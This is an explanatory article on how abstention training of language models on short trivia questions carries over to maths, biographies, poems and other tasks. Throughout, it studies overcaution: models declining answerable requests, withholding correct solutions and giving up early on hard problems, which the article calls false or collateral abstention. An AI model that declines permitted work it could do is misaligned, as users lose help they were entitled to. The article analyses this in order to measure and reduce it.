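# How abstention trained on short factual questions spreads to other tasks and domains

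## How models are taught to say "I don't know"

In research on large language models, abstention means declining to answer a question because the model doesn't know the answer or because there isn't one. It can be a bare "I don't know", or a longer reply that points out a missing detail or a false assumption. Researchers have mostly trained models to abstain on short trivia questions, whose answers a computer can easily check. People then use the same models for medical queries, arithmetic, essays and stories. How far abstention carries over to these other tasks is disputed, as is whether it does more good than harm there.

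A model abstains when it cannot answer reliably. In a safety refusal, it turns down a harmful request because answering would be unsafe, even though it may be able to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction, but researchers in the field use the terms more loosely. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts both as abstention, and one widely copied training method has "refusal" in its name although it has nothing to do with harm.

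### Closed-book questions and the pull towards guessing

In pre-training, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict words across a vast body of text and stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that make up the network. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested how much a model had stored by asking it questions without giving it any documents to consult. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students take from memory. Two of the question sets they used, Natural Questions (from web searches) and TriviaQA (from quiz-league websites), are still standard. Each question has a short reference answer. They also noticed that their model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

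Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does nothing to discourage guessing. Each example pairs a question with its correct answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. Because every example includes an answer, the data contain no examples of abstaining.

Scoring also encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than a blank, so a model tuned for such a score should always guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

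*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Natural Questions before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model abstained on 32.5% of the questions when a prompt told it to abstain if uncertain. After fine-tuning, it abstained on none. Right answers rose from 23.0% to 30.1%, and wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 69.9%.

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also reduce its accuracy on facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on closed-book questions and varied the share that the model had never answered correctly in repeated tries. The model learned those answers slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A version trained only on such questions scored 37.5% at the best stopping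 point and 25.8% after fifty passes through the data, and its score on questions that the original model had always got right dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping training early avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in their training data. If those responses are confident answers, the model learns to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer. This suggests that abstention could be taught by pairing those training questions with "I don't know" instead.

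### Refusal-aware tuning, step by step

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first run the model on every training question before fine-tuning and compare its answers with the reference answers. They label questions where the two match as certain and the rest as uncertain. They then rewrite the targets, the text the model learns to produce, to include a statement of certainty, and fine-tune on both sets in the standard way. The model is trained to predict only the answer and the statement of certainty, not the question.

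The training targets can take two forms. In the first, the correct answer is followed by a fixed prompt asking whether it was accurate, and then by a verdict. In the second, an expression of ignorance replaces the answer to every uncertain question. The table below shows two questions from the paper's case studies in both forms, assuming that both questions were in the training set and that, before this training, the model gave the answers shown.

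| | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is Lion Air headquartered? | What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? |
| Model's own answer | Jakarta | Music |
| Reference answer | Jakarta | Physics |
| Target with the answer kept | Jakarta. I am sure. | Physics. I am unsure. |
| Target with the answer replaced | Jakarta. | I don't know. |

If the answer is kept, the user still sees a guess and can decide what to do with it. Wen and colleagues would call this partial abstention. Zhang and colleagues preferred this form because replacing the answer discards a good label, so the model is never trained on "Physics". Discarding it might be an advantage, though, because keeping the answer means training on facts the model lacks, which Gekhman and colleagues found to be harmful. The harm is probably small here, because R-Tuning makes a single pass through the data and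 the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment came late in training. Most later work replaces the answer instead, and papers from 2025 and 2026 that compare themselves with "R-Tuning" generally mean that version.

Researchers differ in how they define a known question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues test each question once, so its label depends on luck. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sample ten answers and by default require all ten to be right, so they would label it unknown. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sample 256 answers and call a question unknown only if every one is wrong, so they would almost certainly label it known. A stricter definition gives more questions an "I don't know" label, and Cheng and colleagues found that the more questions carry that label,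 the more readily the tuned model declines to answer.

Some of the labels are also wrong. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point out that a lucky guess can get a question labelled as known when the model doesn't really know the answer. To address this, they fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activations and train only on the quarter of questions farthest from its dividing line. Correct answers can also be marked wrong. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that automatic grading had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. In one case the model had given an actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the reference said Kate Mulgrew. Under refusal-aware tuning, a mismatch like that would train a model to say it doesn't know something it had answered correctly. Looser matching reduces the problem, though Cheng and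 colleagues found that their matching rule agreed with human graders only about 90% of the time.

### The reinforcement-learning version

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires no target text, but a designer has to set the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues use +1, 0 and −1.

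The training method samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a two-way reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both score −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward gives abstentions 0 instead, which is above the new average of −0.5, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. If the group contained one abstention and one correct answer, the average would be +0.5 and training would push the model away from abstaining. Training therefore favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, a decision threshold of one half.

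The same arithmetic explains why two-way rewards eliminate abstention. Training discourages an abstention in any group that also contains a correct answer, and doesn't reinforce it in the others. Wei and colleagues found that the abstention rate quickly fell to almost zero.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scheme that sets the three numbers differently, so that an expression of uncertainty earns as much as a correct answer. A model could get full marks by abstaining on every question, but the trained model abstained on 55.2% of one set of trivia questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper attributes this to training that changes the model's behaviour as little as possible.

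In pilot runs, Gao and colleagues found that models trained with fixed rewards often ended up abstaining on every question. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, so the rewards push the model toward abstaining. Once it always abstains, all the responses in a group score the same and learning stops. Gao and colleagues instead give abstaining a reward of +1 if no sampled answer in the group is correct, and otherwise the same reward as a wrong answer. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, trained and tested on Natural Questions.

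| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Refusal-aware tuning, answer replaced | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Reward that depends on the group | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

In one set-up, every method that teaches abstention cuts wrong answers by more than two thirds. Refusal-aware tuning also cuts right answers by over a third. The group-dependent reward preserves right answers but leaves more wrong ones than the fixed three-way reward. These effects seem to vary with the set-up. When Wei and colleagues trained the same base model with the three-way reward, right answers on Natural Questions barely moved, from 43.9% to 43.8%, while wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%.

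The lost right answers are examples of false abstention, the main hazard of all such training. False abstention means declining a request that the model could have met acceptably. It is easy to count on trivia. An and colleagues run the original and tuned models on the same questions and look for those that the original answered correctly and the tuned one declines. Cheng and colleagues found that supervised tuning produced many such cases. They reduced the number by training on pairs of responses in which a correct answer ranks above "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" ranks above the model's own answer only where that answer was wrong. An essay or a story has no reference answer, so whether the model could have met the request acceptably is a matter of judgment.

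### Unknown and unanswerable questions

An unknown question has an answer, but the model being trained would get it wrong. DuBridge's field, for example, is on record, and another model may well name it correctly. Unanswerable questions have no answer that any model could give. Some leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for abstention, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a falsehood, such as a request to explain why mice can catch cats, which comes from one of the test sets that Zhang and colleagues used.

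Labels in the literature do not always match this distinction. The "answer unknown" category in AbstentionBench contains questions that nobody can answer, which makes them unanswerable in the sense used here. Its "stale" category covers events after the model's training. Those questions have answers, so they are closer to unknown ones.

The two kinds call for different evidence. A careful reader can spot the gap in the dog question without knowing anything about the model, but nothing in the wording of the DuBridge question shows that a given model will miss it, so abstaining there depends on some signal about what the model knows. Questions about invented things are hard to place in either kind. Zhang and colleagues' test material includes one about the lifespan of the Leogoteo, a creature that does not exist, and it reads just like a question about an obscure real animal. *PhantomBench*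 (2026), a test built from non-existent concepts, found that models behave on them much as they do on rare real ones. Training on unknown questions could plausibly, then, also change how models treat made-up ones.

### New subjects, new tasks, new formats

A model trained to abstain on short factual questions may later face three kinds of change. The subject can change while the form of the question stays the same, as when a model trained on general knowledge is tested on biomedical questions from BioASQ. The task can change from recalling a fact to solving a problem in several steps or writing a page of prose. Gao and colleagues include GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to examine this kind of change. The prompt and answer format can also change, so that the model gets a different instruction or has to pick from a list of options instead of writing the answer itself.

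In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) named three shifts that a useful method should withstand, which are subject matter, format and solvability. Solvability is the shift from answerable to unanswerable questions. It changes the reason for abstaining and can occur alongside any other shift. The paper studied models trained to estimate the probability that an answer is right. A model's estimates could remain as accurate in a new field, and the model could still abstain at the wrong times.

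Papers often report results as "out-of-domain" or "out-of-distribution", but the test questions may closely resemble the training questions. In one experiment Zhang and colleagues divided a single collection of factual questions by topic, trained on some topics and called the others out-of-domain. An and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on three more sets of short factual questions. When the test differs more from the training data, it tends to differ in several ways at once. Gao and colleagues use ARC-Challenge to test a new format, but its multiple-choice questions are about science, so for a model trained on web searches the range of subjects changes too. A jump in abstention could come from either the new format or the new subjects.

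## Which declines on other tasks are wanted

If a model trained to abstain on trivia begins to decline a quarter of the medical questions it receives, the training helped where the model would have answered wrongly and did harm where it would have answered correctly. The number of declines doesn't show how often each happened, because that depends on how the same model would have answered if it had tried.

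When a model declines a task that differs from the training questions in type or subject, the decline is wanted transfer if it leaves the user better off than an attempt would have. It is collateral abstention if the user would have been at least as well off with the attempt.

"The same model" could mean the model before or after abstention training, which can change a model's abilities as well as its willingness to answer. Suppose the original model could solve a problem and the tuned one can't. The tuned model is right to decline, but the user has still lost a solution because of the training. So the tuned model's own attempt is the right comparison for judging a decline, but judging the training requires a comparison with the original model's attempt.

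Models also sample their responses, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another. A decline should therefore be compared with the average result of trying. If a model would solve a problem nine times in ten, declining is a mistake even though one try in ten would have failed.

Some common measures of excess caution leave this comparison out. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists one of them, the over-conservativeness score, which is the share of questions a system declines among those labelled as ones it should answer. Suppose the labels record only whether a question has an answer, and a model would get 60 of 100 answerable questions right. If it answers those 60 and declines the other 40, its over-conservativeness score is 40%, even though it would have got all 40 wrong.

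### Six requests

Suppose a model replies "I don't know" to each of the requests below.

| Request | What the model would have produced | Verdict on declining |
|---|---|---|
| The year a minor canal opened | A wrong year, stated plainly | Wanted |
| A tank fills at 12 litres a minute. How long does it take to fill? | A time based on an invented capacity | Wanted, though a better reply exists |
| The same problem with a 300-litre tank | 25 minutes, which is right | Collateral |
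| A hard proof that the user can check | A valid proof three times in ten | Collateral if checking is cheap |
| A biography of someone the model half knows | Ten statements, five of them invented | Collateral if the model can tell which five |
| A poem about autumn | A competent poem | Collateral |

The canal question is the most like those used in ordinary abstention training, and declining it counts as transfer only if the training didn't cover its subject. A wrong year does harm because the user can't tell it from a right one without looking it up, which they would also do after an "I don't know".

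The two tank problems differ only in whether they give the capacity. A model that had learned to decline arithmetic in general would decline both, which is right only for the problem that omits the capacity. The best reply to that problem states that the capacity is missing and gives the time in minutes as the capacity in litres divided by 12.

Researchers disagree about which replies to incomplete problems count as abstentions. Under the grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), a reply counts if it points out a fault in the question or makes assumptions. A reply that assumed the tank holds 300 litres and answered "25 minutes" could therefore count. Wen and colleagues include replies that refute the question but exclude those that ignore or reframe it. A reported abstention rate on incomplete problems may include some helpful replies.

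The proof shows that an attempt can be worth making even when it will probably be wrong. Suppose a valid proof would save the user eight hours of work and checking any proof takes one hour. Three attempts in ten save a net seven hours each and the rest lose one hour each, so an attempt saves 1.4 hours on average, while declining saves none. Now suppose that the user can't check the proof and would waste sixteen hours by relying on an invalid one. With the same model and theorem, an attempt then loses 8.8 hours on average, so the model should decline, or at least give a clear warning.

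A short biography that gives only the five facts and says what is missing would serve the user better than a full attempt, which mixes in five inventions, or a full decline, which leaves out the facts. The test should therefore consider the best attempt the model could make, not just its default one. If the model can't tell its facts from its inventions, it can't write the short biography and has to choose between hedging all ten statements and declining.

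A request for a poem has no single correct answer, and a weak poem wastes only a minute of the user's time. If abstention training leads a model to decline creative prompts it could handle, that is one of the clearest cases of collateral abstention.

### Full and partial abstention

The biography and the incomplete tank problem both call for something between an answer and a refusal. An early version of the survey by Wen and colleagues left little room for this because its formula made abstention a yes-or-no decision. A system scored how far the request could be answered, how confident the model was in its response, and how well the request and response fitted human values. It abstained if any score fell below its threshold.

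In the version published in 2025, Wen and colleagues let abstention take any value from 0 to 1. At 0 the system returns its response, at 1 it abstains fully, and in between it abstains partially. If any of the three scores is zero, the system abstains fully. Otherwise, the system's designer decides how to combine the scores, such as with a weighted average. The incomplete tank problem would score low on whether it can be answered, and the canal question would score low on the model's confidence. The third score mostly concerns harm and personal opinions, so it matters little here.

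A scale suits the biography better than a yes-or-no choice, but one number can't show what the model has held back. A value of 0.5 might describe a ten-statement biography with five statements removed, or one that keeps all ten and puts "possibly" in front of each. The first is much more useful if the model removed the right five.

Another option is to keep the answer and hedge it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models to hedge according to how much their answers vary when someone repeats the question, while leaving the underlying answers unchanged. A model trained this way might give the canal's date as "possibly 1843". The user still gets an answer, so this is not strictly a false abstention. But Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less willing to accept a system's responses. This helps when the response is wrong,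 but some users will also reject correct responses, and for them the effect is much the same as a decline.

### Should one policy cover every task?

There is a simple argument that abstention learned on trivia ought to apply everywhere:

1. A model should decline when its answer is probably wrong.
2. Being probably wrong is the same thing in every task.
3. So one policy, declining when the answer is probably wrong, should cover every task.

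If this is sound, researchers should want the whole policy to transfer, and a model that answers a medical question it will probably get wrong has failed to apply what it learned. OpenAI has proposed something similar for benchmarks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Tasks would ask for a response only when the model is confident, and would penalize wrong answers but not "I don't know".

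Some errors do more harm than others, and the first premise holds only where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Let a right answer be worth 1, a decline 0, and a wrong answer −λ. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering is better on average than declining when *p* − (1 − *p*)λ is above zero, which means when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives this threshold for a model that already has a candidate answer and can judge it well. When λ is 1, as in the three-way reward, the threshold is one half, and the model should decline when it is probably wrong. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should decline unless it is more than 99% sure. If a wrong suggestion for a film title does a ninth as much harm as a right one does good, the model should offer any guess with a better than 10% chance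 of being right.

One response is to make λ an input to the policy. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training a family of policies, each suited to a different penalty, and a benchmark's instructions can state the penalty. But people asking for help seldom state one, so the model has to infer it from the request. Training on trivia with one fixed penalty gives a model no chance to learn that its threshold for answering should change with the penalty. Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure how well models infer the penalty and adjust to it. According to *UtilityBench* (2026), several existing measures don't settle how to evaluate the choice between answering and refusing when the consequences vary by input.

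Some answers are also quick to check, and a wrong answer that the user will catch does little damage. In the proof example, the user who can check gains seven hours from a valid proof and loses one from an invalid one, so λ is 1/7 and the threshold is one in eight. For the user who can't, λ is 2 and the threshold is two in three. The model's chance of success is three in ten, so it should attempt the proof for the first user and decline for the second. This seems to be just another difference in how much a wrong answer hurts relative to how much a right one helps, but it means the correct threshold can depend on who is asking, which may not be clear from the wording of the problem. The model could offer the proof with a warning that it needs checking.

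How likely a model is to be wrong depends partly on how long it works, so the second premise is less safe than it looks. *Honesty over Accuracy* makes this point about reasoning under a limited computing budget, where confidence depends on the solver, the budget and the checking procedure as well as on the problem. If a model finds the proof in 30% of attempts, it has about an 83% chance of finding it at least once in five independent attempts, and a proof-checking program could then pick out the valid one. Thinking longer about the canal probably won't produce a date the model never stored, although a web search might.

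The definition still works if we fix the budget and ask how likely the model is to be wrong within it, but the tasks differ in practice. On a short factual question, the model decides whether to give an answer it can produce at once, while on a hard problem it may have to decide, before it has any answer, whether to keep working. Abstention training that uses only short questions might therefore teach the model to give up early on hard problems.

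Answers that are partly right cause a different problem for the second premise. Almost any long biography contains an error, so a policy of declining whenever the full text is probably wrong would mean declining to write nearly all of them. If each of ten statements is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. The obvious fix is to apply the policy to each statement separately, keeping those that are 90% likely to be right and dropping those that are 20% likely. This works well for a biography, whose statements mostly stand alone, but less well for a proof, where one false step can undermine everything after it. Dropping a statement can also mislead readers if it is the one they most needed.

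Finally, some tasks have no fact to know, so a poem about autumn has no probability of being false. Even if a defender replaced "wrong" with "unacceptable to the user" so that the policy applied to poems, the model should nearly always try, because a bad draft does so little harm that the threshold falls almost to zero. A signal that tracks whether a model remembers a fact also may not predict whether its poem will please the user. The defender's reply works better for the factual parts of creative work. A ballad about a real shipwreck may get the year wrong, and the model can flag that without refusing to write the ballad.

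The single policy meets these objections only if it is broadened to declining whenever trying would do more harm than good on average. The broader policy gives sensible results for all six requests, but it is much harder to learn from trivia, where the penalty for an error is usually fixed, nobody checks the answer before using it, extra thought helps little, and answers are a few words long. A model could learn to abstain perfectly on trivia and still have the wrong threshold for proofs or poems.

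### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The three-way reward follows the same order. The ranking doesn't set how confident a model should be before it answers, since it is equally consistent with declining below 10% confidence and declining below 90%. OpenAI addresses the stakes separately, asking models to express uncertainty when it would or should change what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when an error could cause serious harm.

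The examples that accompany the ranking treat recall and reasoning differently. One asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters computed from the word that a model is unlikely to have memorised. OpenAI wants the model to say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool, and rejects a wrong guess even when it begins with "I believe". Another example is a hard problem from a mathematics contest. Replying that the problem is too hard is a violation, as is a confident wrong solution. Trying several approaches and then admitting failure is only a minor issue, as is a flawed solution that flags a doubtful assumption. OpenAI doesn't explain the contrast, but a plausible reason is that the user can inspect the working in a flawed solution, whereas a wrong hash is useless.

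When a request is incomplete, OpenAI asks models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to make an attempt. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention the assumption. It should also go ahead despite some ambiguity if its output goes straight into another program. But if a user asks for a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI wants the model to ask about him first, and marks a generic card as a violation. Holding back a piece of creative writing can therefore be right when a question would lead to a better one.

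For longer answers, OpenAI's advice is close to applying the policy to each statement. A model should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, and can qualify a doubtful part where it appears. OpenAI also doesn't require creative writing to be true where a reasonable user wouldn't expect it to be. If a user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, the model should still write the poem and suggest that the user double-check the count. The model should also avoid being vague when it has useful information. If asked why one company wants to buy another, it should give the reported reasons and note that they haven't been officially confirmed. OpenAI marks the answer "it's hard to say" as a violation.

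These examples agree with the counterfactual test in most of the six cases, but they date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance written for pre-reasoning models. Some of the examples may have changed in that revision. The same notes describe a March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model as reducing "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, so OpenAI evidently considers excess caution a fault in its products.

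The models don't always follow the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering every section that concerns text conversations. The share of compliant responses rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts were spread thinly over 225 points of guidance, so these totals are weak evidence about abstention in particular. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader.

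Anthropic is less specific in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In its summary, Anthropic asks for high standards of honesty and substantive help but gives no rule for factual uncertainty. It explains that models need to apply broad principles in new situations, because specific rules can work badly when a model follows them too rigidly or meets a case nobody anticipated. A model that learned to decline when unsure on trivia and then applied that rule to a poem would be an example, though Anthropic doesn't discuss it.

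## Transfer of judgment and transfer of caution

To abstain well, a model needs good ranking and a sensible decision threshold. Ranking is how well the model's confidence orders the items it would get right above those it would get wrong. The decision threshold is the confidence below which the model abstains.

Abstention training can change how a model ranks questions by its chance of answering them correctly, and it can change the threshold below which the model declines to answer. Either change can carry over to a new task without the other. The model keeps its judgment if the ranking carries over, but only its caution if all that carries over is the threshold or a habit of declining about half of what people ask. On a task the model is good at, caution without judgment mostly makes it decline questions it would have answered correctly.

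### The threshold that a reward sets

A model that scores +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer should answer only when its probability *p* of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), as derived earlier. A designer who wants a threshold of *t* should therefore set λ to *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

The same rule appears in other forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) scores a right answer 1 − *t*, a wrong answer −*t* and an abstention 0, so the expected score from answering is *p* − *t*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses a version from Kalai and colleagues that scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. The three versions differ only in how the scores are scaled or shifted, so the best decisions are the same in all of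 them.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the three-way reward fixes the threshold for answering at one half, however hard the questions are. They add a bonus for abstaining that grows as the model's success rate on a question falls, and becomes a penalty when that rate is above one half. This strengthens the incentive to abstain below one half and to answer above it, but the threshold is still one half.

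A model with a fixed threshold can decline at different rates in different domains. With a threshold of 75%, it might decline most questions about minor canals and hardly any about school arithmetic. If it declines the same share of both, something has probably gone wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 trivia questions right. After abstention training, it declines 60 of those 400 and 490 of the 600 it would get wrong, so it declines 55% overall. The same model can solve 900 of 1,000 maths problems. The table shows four ways it might behave on them. All the numbers are invented.

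| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers lost by declining | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, after training | 340 | 110 | 60 | 490 |
| Maths, never declines | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths, good ranking and a suitable threshold | 875 | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| Maths, good ranking, declines 55% | 449 | 1 | 451 | 99 |
| Maths, declines 55% at random | 405 | 45 | 495 | 55 |

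With good ranking and a suitable threshold, 97.8% of the model's maths answers are right, up from 90% if it never declined. If it instead copies its 55% abstention rate and declines at random, it withholds 495 right answers, and still only 90% of the answers it gives are right.

In the fourth row, the model has kept its judgment but is too cautious. It declines the 550 problems it is least sure of, which include nearly all those it would get wrong but also half of those it would get right. It scores worse than it would with the suitable threshold unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 22 times the reward for a right one.

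### What the usual measures leave out

Average precision, which Zhang and colleagues use to evaluate R-Tuning, measures only ranking. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers from most to least confident, find the share of answers so far that are right at each right answer, and average those shares. The calculation doesn't use the threshold, so the two well-ranked maths models get the same average precision, although one gives 426 more right answers than the other. Even the model that declines at random could match them, if its confidence comes from a separate question and it ignores that confidence when deciding whether to answer.

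Average precision also depends on how easy the task is. A random ordering would score about 0.90 on these maths problems and 0.40 on the trivia. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem because a random ordering scores 0.5 on any task. As Terven and colleagues explain, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Like average precision, it ignores the threshold.

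Refusal rates on unanswerable or unsolvable items have the opposite fault. In the example, the model with the suitable threshold declines 80% of the problems it can't solve and the over-cautious one declines 99%. A model that declined everything would score 100%. Measures that also look at the other items separate them:

| Behaviour on maths | Unsolvable problems declined | Solvable problems answered | Share of declines that were warranted |
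|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, suitable threshold | 80% | 97.2% | 76.2% |
| Good ranking, declines 55% | 99% | 49.9% | 18.0% |
| Declines 55% at random | 55% | 45.0% | 10.0% |

Pan and colleagues call the first column abstention recall and the last abstention precision, and combine them in a single score, F1. Recall alone would be misleading for a Llama model they trained on pairs of responses in which "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer. On the Known Unknowns test set, the model had high recall but low precision, and its accuracy was 69.6%, while other methods scored above 87%. Abstention precision also has a weakness as a measure of transfer, because it depends on how many items the model would get wrong. Declining at random would give a precision of 60% on the trivia and 10% on the maths.

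Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, used two measures like those in the first two columns. They instructed or trained models to decline all questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers. They took 394 topics from a knowledge graph, a database of how things relate to each other, and arranged them in a hierarchy. Generalization is the share of questions about narrower topics, such as the Nile, that the model also declines. Specificity is the share of questions about broader or neighbouring topics, such as oceans, that it still answers.

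A model that declines everything scores 100% on generalization and 0% on specificity. If it declines at random, the two scores add up to 100% however often it declines, so only the excess over 100% shows that it is being selective. When Vasisht and colleagues instructed Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, to avoid a topic without giving it examples, it scored 6.0% on generalization and 97.9% on specificity, barely better than random. With examples in the prompt, it scored 97.6% and 23.3%, so it declined far more without becoming very selective.

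Supervised fine-tuning gave generalization of 76–85% and specificity of 59–78% across four open models. The models therefore declined 22–41% of the questions about broader and neighbouring topics, even though their training data included ordinary answers to questions outside the forbidden topic. The declining they were taught clearly spread too far. But the models knew plenty about rivers, so this result shows how a ban on a topic spreads and offers little evidence of how well models recognize what they don't know.

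For each task, a study of transfer should report all four counts in the first table. To get the last two, researchers must make the model answer the questions it declined. They should also run the original model on the same questions to detect any loss of ability. The four counts give the share of questions answered (coverage), the share of answers that are wrong (selective risk), the false abstention rate and the score under any penalty.

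A model may rank questions well by how likely it is to get them right but set a bad threshold for declining. The counts can miss this, so a study also needs to measure ranking. One way is to compare the model's decisions with a confidence score at the same number of declines. If the model declines 200 questions, the researchers find the 200 with the lowest confidence and check which set contains fewer questions the model would have answered correctly. Moon did this for 12 versions of small open models. Per 100 declines, the models' own decisions lost about 7 more right answers than a score based on asking them whether their answer was correct. They did no worse than a score based on asking beforehand whether they knew the answer. Both comparisons were fragile, and the second changed when Moon graded answers with a fixed matching rule instead of a language model.

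### Cut-offs moved to a new dataset

In practice, a model or a separate filter abstains when some internal score falls below a cut-off. In theory, the cut-off is a probability of being right, which would mean the same thing on every task. If scores run lower on a new task, the old cut-off leads to more abstention, even when every right answer scores above every wrong one. Calibration converts scores into probabilities that match how often the answers are right, and it would fix this if the same conversion also held on the new task.

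Terven and colleagues tested whether trained judgment transfers to a different set of questions. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer each question, and trained a second copy to judge whether the answer was correct. They calibrated the judge's scores on 500 TriviaQA questions and released an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct was above a threshold. On other TriviaQA questions, this released 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. Using the original model's calibrated confidence instead released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On Natural Questions, with the calibration unchanged, the trained judge still beat the original confidence score, but it scored worse than declining every question because it released too many wrong answers given the penalty for them.

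The cut-off can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets a cut-off to keep errors below a chosen limit. A cut-off set on Natural Questions led to no answers on TriviaQA. When a cut-off set on one multiple-choice test was used on another, one model answered 28.8% of the new questions, compared with 69.5% when the cut-off was set on the new test, and two other models answered none. These failures look like excess caution partly because the method abstains when it can't support its error limit. Natural Questions and TriviaQA both consist of short factual questions, so a cut-off can fail even without a large change of task.

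*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests another reason for such failures. A model's probability for its top option depends on how many options there are, so a single cut-off for that probability may not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. Random guessing, for example, is right half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten.

### Ranking that transferred without its cut-off

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) separated ranking from the cut-off more directly. They froze a language model's parameters and trained a small network to adjust the model's activations so that the model could choose between two answers or say "cannot answer". They used three tasks that supply the relevant text. αNLI asks which of two explanations best fits a pair of observations, HellaSwag asks which ending best continues a passage, and MuSiQue asks questions that require combining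 several passages. For αNLI and HellaSwag, they made unanswerable versions by replacing the supplied text with unrelated text. The network therefore learned to detect information missing from the supplied text, which is a different skill from detecting gaps in the model's memory.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a network trained on αNLI ranked HellaSwag problems by answerability well (AUROC 0.93). Decisions about when to decline transferred less well. A network trained on MuSiQue declined 27% of answerable HellaSwag problems and 26% of answerable αNLI problems. When Luo and colleagues reset its cut-off for each new task, the share of correct responses, including warranted declines, rose from 68% to 74% on HellaSwag and from 73% to 81% on αNLI. They conclude that most of the loss came from the decision rule.

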